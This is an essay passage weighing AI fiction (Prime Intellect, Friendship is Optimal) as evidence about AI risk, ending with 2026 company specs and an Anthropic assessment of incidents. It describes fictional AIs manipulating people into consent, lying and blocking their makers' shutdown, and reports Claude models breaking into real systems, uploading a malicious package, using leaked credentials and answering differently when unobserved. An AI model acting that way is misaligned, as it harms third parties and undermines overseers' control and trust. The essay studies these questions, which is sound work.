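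In a later LessWrong discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Failed Utopia #4-2*, a commenter who found the story sexist pointed out that others were calling its world a great utopia. Another replied that the story was meant to show one of countless ways to fail when a Friendly AI is almost right. The LessWrong post *My Favorite Depiction of Utopia* lists it among "utopian (or utopia-adjacent)" worlds, despite the story's title.

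The same list includes *Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 story by a LessWrong member called Iceman. In his announcement of the story, which appears on the same page as his later post *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016), he thanks people on the forum for helping to edit it. According to the blurb on Shortform's *Friendship is Optimal* page, Hanna, the head of a games studio, wins the contract for an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony* and builds an AI, Princess Celestia, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Fans call the AI CelestAI. It uploads people's minds into a simulated world, where they live as ponies, and according to TV Tropes it tries to satisfy each person as much as possible.

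The blurb also says all of this will be "completely consensual". CelestAI does need a person's agreement before it uploads them, but according to TV Tropes, it understands people well enough to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree. It also lies when that helps, withholds much better medical care that it could give to people who don't upload, and offers no way to upload and remain human.

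| Machine | What it optimises | Consent it needs | What it does to non-humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | Protection from harm, then obedience to people's orders | None for a rescue or for the Change; afterwards, a wish needs the consent of anyone else it affects | Overwrites animals and aliens and keeps static copies |
| The machine in "Failed Utopia #4-2" | Human happiness, within its maker's list of precautions | None for moving people or separating couples | Creates new partners to suit people |
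| CelestAI | Human values, "through friendship and ponies" | Agreement to uploading, which it can obtain by manipulation | Turns planets into computing hardware; uploads or spares aliens close enough to its definition of "human"; creates ponies as companions |

Prime Intellect could have asked people before the Change, since it can talk to everyone at once. But the First Law would not have let it accept a refusal, because anyone who refused would eventually have died. CelestAI can accept a refusal, and people who keep refusing grow old and die. A machine that respects people's choices will therefore let some people die whom Prime Intellect would have saved.

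People can also come to endorse something they never chose, as most of us do with being born. Prime Intellect has no good way to find out whether people endorse the world after the Change, because nobody can leave it. Allowing people to die would have given it some evidence, and would have given Caroline what she wanted without affecting anyone else.

Some readers would choose to live in CelestAI's world. TV Tropes says that some people needed to be told the story was cosmic horror and not wish fulfilment. Its spin-off *Caelum est Conterrens*, whose title is meant to be Latin for "heaven is terrifying", had a similar reception. A LessWrong member called chaosmage wrote in the title of a post on 6 March 2013, "I frankly don't see how this is a horror story", and the post drew 49 comments. Stories like these are nominally warnings, but they seem mainly to make many readers want the utopia,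 and Prime Intellect's world can have the same effect.

Part of the disagreement is about whether an uploaded person is the same person. A commenter on *A Tentative Dialogue with a Friendly Boxed Super AGI*, a story posted on LessWrong, argued that uploading solves none of your problems and at best creates another version of you who doesn't have them. The same commenter thought that people who regard a simulated copy as another self would tend to agree that *Friendship is Optimal* ends well, even if they disliked the process. The same question applies to Prime Intellect's world. If a copy is not the original, the Change may have killed everyone it was supposed to save, and Caroline may have died again when Prime Intellect rebuilt her after the rabies.

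CelestAI also creates new pony minds as companions for the people it uploads. A post called *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for the science-fiction setting Eldraeverse, objects to making thinking beings as tools for satisfying others. CelestAI's defenders can answer that the ponies enjoy full and varied lives, and that parents don't always have children for the child's sake either. But CelestAI designs its ponies to fit someone else's wishes, and parents have nothing like that power.

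### How much the destroyed aliens count

Somebody could be content with an unchosen, endless life and still condemn Prime Intellect for what it did to the aliens. If each of the 429 planets with the most complex life mattered as much as Earth, Prime Intellect sacrificed 429 worlds to make one safer. Williams also states "flatly" in his essay that most animals are conscious. If he is right, Prime Intellect removed an enormous number of conscious beings when it removed Earth's animals.

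Prime Intellect's defenders can point to the static copies it stores. Caroline's rabid dog was one of them, so a stored animal can live again, and perhaps the aliens can too. If so, Prime Intellect has suspended the aliens, which is less bad than killing them. But it has no plan to wake them, and for an alien, being suspended forever is hard to tell apart from being dead.

The aliens are also a poor argument against immortality itself, because Prime Intellect could have cured Caroline and everyone else without removing them. They don't clearly justify the ending, either. The Earth that Lawrence and Caroline wake up on has wolves and rabbits, so some animals have come back, and the aliens may have too. But if the crash simply destroyed Prime Intellect's memory, it also destroyed its copies of the aliens, so they can't be revived.

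## Whether a novel can be evidence about AI risk

The deleted aliens, the lock-out and Caroline's boredom are inventions. Williams could have written a Prime Intellect that spared the aliens without changing anything about real AI. Yudkowsky calls forgetting this "generalization from fictional evidence". LessWrong's page *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003.

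### Yudkowsky's objection

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that more than half the time when he brings up advanced AI, people reply with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thinks they use these stories like cases from history, even though they don't believe the events happened. For example, when someone proposes building a very smart AI, someone else objects that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

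Writers choose events because they make a good story. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that films hardly ever show humankind suddenly going extinct. Sudden extinction wouldn't be much fun to watch, though it may be much more likely than human heroes fighting off robot warriors.

Correcting for this bias would not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. A real author has to pick one weapon. Each added detail makes the story less probable, even if it also makes it more vivid.

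He thinks the worst damage borrowed stories do is to stop people from imagining anything else. He calls the scenario of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so 98 bits would cut 2<sup>100</sup> of them down to four. Nearly all the evidence is needed to find the few possibilities worth discussing, and a person who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that step.

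Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. Someone had cited a Vernor Vinge character as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending someone who did not exist. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected to happen.

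It is easy to make the same mistake about Prime Intellect. "It deleted the aliens because Lawrence defined 'human' too narrowly" is true of the plot, but as a claim about AI, it has to be weakened considerably, to "Williams thought this would make sense in his story".

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weaker. Take the claim that a powerful AI with the Three Laws would behave like Prime Intellect:

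*odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this novel existing if the claim is true ÷ chance of it existing if the claim is false)*

Williams wrote the book in 1994 without having seen an AI like Prime Intellect, so he was about as likely to write it whether the claim is true or false. A reader who gave the claim one chance in ten should therefore still give it about one in ten after reading the book. The book might be slight evidence for the claim if Williams is a good judge of these things, but he has also said directly what he expects, and on several points it differs from his plot.

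### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, answered Yudkowsky in January 2010 with *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*. He agreed that fiction can't provide much evidence but argued that it can provide insight. One of the main forms of insight is a hypothesis that the reader had never considered but that deserves a non-negligible probability. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing because it would already have thought of every hypothesis, but people have limited time and imagination.

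In the formula above, insight changes the term for the odds before reading. Someone who has never thought of a possibility in effect gives it odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero.

Some commenters were less keen on fiction. One argued that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis, because "what could happen?" is a more useful question than "what would make an entertaining story?" Another said *1984* had given them an amazing new perspective but, in retrospect, had made them too paranoid. Readers therefore need to check a novel's insights by some other means.

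Some of the insights in Williams's novel are easy to check without taking Williams's word for them, because anyone can look for gaps in a set of rules by reading them. One possible case in which a machine obeys the rules but produces a result its makers would reject is enough to show a gap. Similarly, a programmer can show that a function fails on negative numbers even if no user has ever typed one. One such gap in the wording of the First Law is its open-ended duty to prevent harm, and another is that this duty takes priority over an order to shut down.

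The novel doesn't show how likely such a gap is to cause a disaster. That depends on how often people would build machines with rules like these, how strictly the machines would follow them, and how often the awkward cases would come up. Williams made up the readings on Lawrence's gauges, so they don't provide this information either.

The ending is harder to check than the disaster. Nothing in the Three Laws implies that a machine will doubt its idea of "human" after 590 years, or that one conversation could then make the machine fail. Williams had to give it a weakness that Caroline could exploit, or his characters would have stayed in Cyberspace forever. Bostrom's remark about films applies here too, so readers should be especially wary of taking comfort from Caroline's victory.

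Charlie Steiner seems to have had a similar distinction in mind when he answered the 2023 LessWrong question about science fiction and transformative AI. He recommended the novel after writing of such stories, "I think none are all that relevant". He may just have thought it a good read, but it is also consistent to value the book for its ideas while giving it no weight as a forecast.

Readers' reactions to the novel are real, even though its events are not. In the LessWrong post *Learning from counterfactuals*, the writer says that imagined catastrophes still inform their decisions because they reacted to them with the same brain they use for everything else. A commenter added that fictional evidence could count like any other, as long as nobody confuses what it is evidence about. On that view, readers' reactions to the novel are evidence about people. Some readers would like to live in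 a world like Prime Intellect's and others are horrified by it, which makes it harder to write down what humanity wants. But these readers are not a representative sample, because they chose to read a long free novel that opens with a warning about extreme sex and violence.

### What the plot takes for granted

Williams accepts another criticism of his book, which he calls "modality starvation". He uses "modality" to mean a new kind of power over the world. A very intelligent machine might find powers that people have missed, but only if those powers exist. Without the Correlation Effect, Prime Intellect cannot move matter, cure Caroline from across the road or carry out the Change.

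Roger Williams thinks a real superintelligence would very likely level off well below Prime Intellect's abilities, closer to those of the helpful but fallible machines in his story *Passages in the Void*. To avoid an accidental takeover like the one in the novel, he suggests not testing an AI on new faster-than-light chips.

If this criticism is right, most of the plot couldn't happen, but the First Law would still cause trouble in a weaker machine. A machine that couldn't undo injuries would have more reason to forbid things, as Prime Intellect did early on when it refused to appear on stage with Lawrence. A weaker machine would also make more mistakes. The real danger would then look more like an overprotective system that is sometimes wrong and won't let anyone overrule it than like Caroline's life in Cyberspace.

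Physics is only one of the assumptions. The plot also needs these:

- Lawrence writes the laws himself, including the definition of "human".
- Prime Intellect goes from talking to controlling all matter in about a night.
- No other machine is powerful enough to oppose it.
- Lawrence alone understands the design, and he keeps the source code secret.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four assumptions and the exotic physics has an even chance of being true of a real AI, and that all five are independent. The chance that all five are true is then 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. The true figure could be far lower, given what physicists know about faster-than-light signals. But different parts of the story depend on different assumptions, and some depend on very few.

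| Part of the story | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A bad definition of "human" decides who counts | Hand-written laws |
| Lawrence can no longer correct the machine | A goal that outranks correction, and enough power to resist it |
| Nobody steps in on the first night | A very fast rise in power, and one programmer who hesitates |
| The Change lasts for 590 years | No rival machine, and physics that allows control of all matter |

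The lock-out requires only that a machine have enough control over its own computers to block a change. It doesn't depend on secret code or new physics, so a reader interested in real AI has more reason to worry about it than about the fate of the book's aliens.

### Iceman's retraction

*Varieties of doom*, a LessWrong essay about the different outcomes people mean by AI doom, reports that Iceman, who wrote *Friendship is Optimal*, has publicly retracted the story as a prediction of the future. He argued that language models work "nothing like" CelestAI because they learn human values from text and don't have utility functions of the kind Yudkowsky's theories predicted. A utility function scores every possible outcome, and a machine built around one tries to bring about the highest-scoring outcome.

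The first of these points also counts against Williams's plot. Prime Intellect gets its idea of a human from Lawrence, whereas a language model learns the concept from an enormous number of uses of the word, including arguments about whether animals or aliens deserve the same protection. The model would at least be able to identify Lawrence's definition as controversial.

The point about utility functions is a weaker objection, because Prime Intellect has ranked Laws and Action Potentials rather than a single score for every outcome. It also resembles a language model in some ways, since it is a conversational program whose memory is a web of associations.

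*Varieties of doom* calls the retraction premature without giving a reason there, but its use of *Friendship is Optimal* suggests one. The essay discusses the fear that machines will surpass people at everything, including friendship, so that even a generous machine would leave them "wallowing in our own inferiority". It suggests that CelestAI gives people pony friends partly so that they don't have to spend all day looking at something better than they are. This problem doesn't depend on how the machine works inside, and Caroline has a version of it. If that is the objection, Iceman could have retracted only the engineering and kept much of the rest.

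The essay is closer to Iceman on the engineering. It says that AIs will probably understand what people mean by their goals before becoming superintelligent, based partly on the hypothesis that different models learn similar representations of their data once they are large enough. The essay presents this prediction as a correction to Bostrom, who wrote that an AI might understand that its programmers meant something else and still pursue the goal they coded. A commenter couldn't make sense of the correction, since Bostrom already grants that the AI understands.

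The important factor may be when a machine comes to understand its makers. If it is still weak, they can use that understanding when they train it, but a machine that understands them only once it is powerful may have no reason to care. Prime Intellect is in the latter position, since it hears Lawrence's argument for the aliens after it has taken control.

The wider dispute is about what the good behaviour of current models proves. The LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* asks whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now think alignment is easier than they once did, because GPT-4 follows directions and keeps to moral constraints fairly well. Defenders of the older view reply that they never doubted an AI would understand human values, only that it would care about them. They say they also always expected AIs to follow instructions while too weak to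 seize power.

Intellect 39, polite and harmless in its metal cage, illustrates that second reply. But it can't help settle the dispute, because both sides expect a weak machine to behave well. Useful evidence would have to come from machines with the ability and opportunity to do real damage.

### AI models in 2026

Some evidence of that kind now exists, along with company documents about how AI models should behave. None of these sources discusses Williams's novel, and the models are far weaker than Prime Intellect.

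OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the limits on that judgement: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

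This approach undercuts the novel's assumption that makers will rely on a few short laws, though it supports Williams's view that such laws cannot cover every case. It also ranks instructions, so a user cannot override OpenAI's boundaries, just as Lawrence could not use the Second Law to override the First. The important difference is that OpenAI tells its models to remain faithful to human oversight, an instruction the Three Laws lack.

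However, a published aim is weak evidence about behaviour. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports OpenAI's statement that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The reporter's question about two drowning men was a similarly poor test of Lawrence's machine.

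Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, from September 2026, deals with the lock-out more directly by requiring models to accept shutdown. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep people in control and to guide the development of models from 2027. Because Microsoft's rule reverses the novel's order of priorities, a machine that followed it would have let Lawrence switch it off even while it was keeping Caroline's heart going, and she would have died. The draft supports the idea that a machine's goals can conflict with shutdown, since otherwise nobody would need the rule, but it can't show that a powerful model would obey.

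The most direct evidence about behaviour comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models were supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Their prompts told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and they broke into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to access a security company's database.

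Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning. The models carried on with their tasks even when this could cause harm, and tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the exercises. Its assessment leaves out a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported.

These incidents support the novel's idea that a machine can do harm without being hostile, just by pursuing what someone asked for. The instructions also had a gap, since no prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The aliens in the novel lost all protection once they did not count as "human", and real companies similarly lost it when a model classed them as simulated.

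But Prime Intellect applies a definition that Lawrence gave it, whereas Mythos 5 seems to have reached its conclusion through a biased reading of the evidence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the earlier context, they were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. When Anthropic edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Mythos 5 didn't take harm seriously enough, which undercuts the novel's picture of a machine that is dangerous because it takes its rule about harm so seriously that it cannot ignore any harm it recognises.

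The incidents also suggest that inspecting a real model is harder than using Lawrence's Debugger. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic asked it follow-up questions, and it was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply.

But correction was still possible. Anthropic could study the records, agree to an outside investigation by the evaluator METR, and test newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still finds the lower rate concerning and is cautious about how far results from a simulation apply to the real world.
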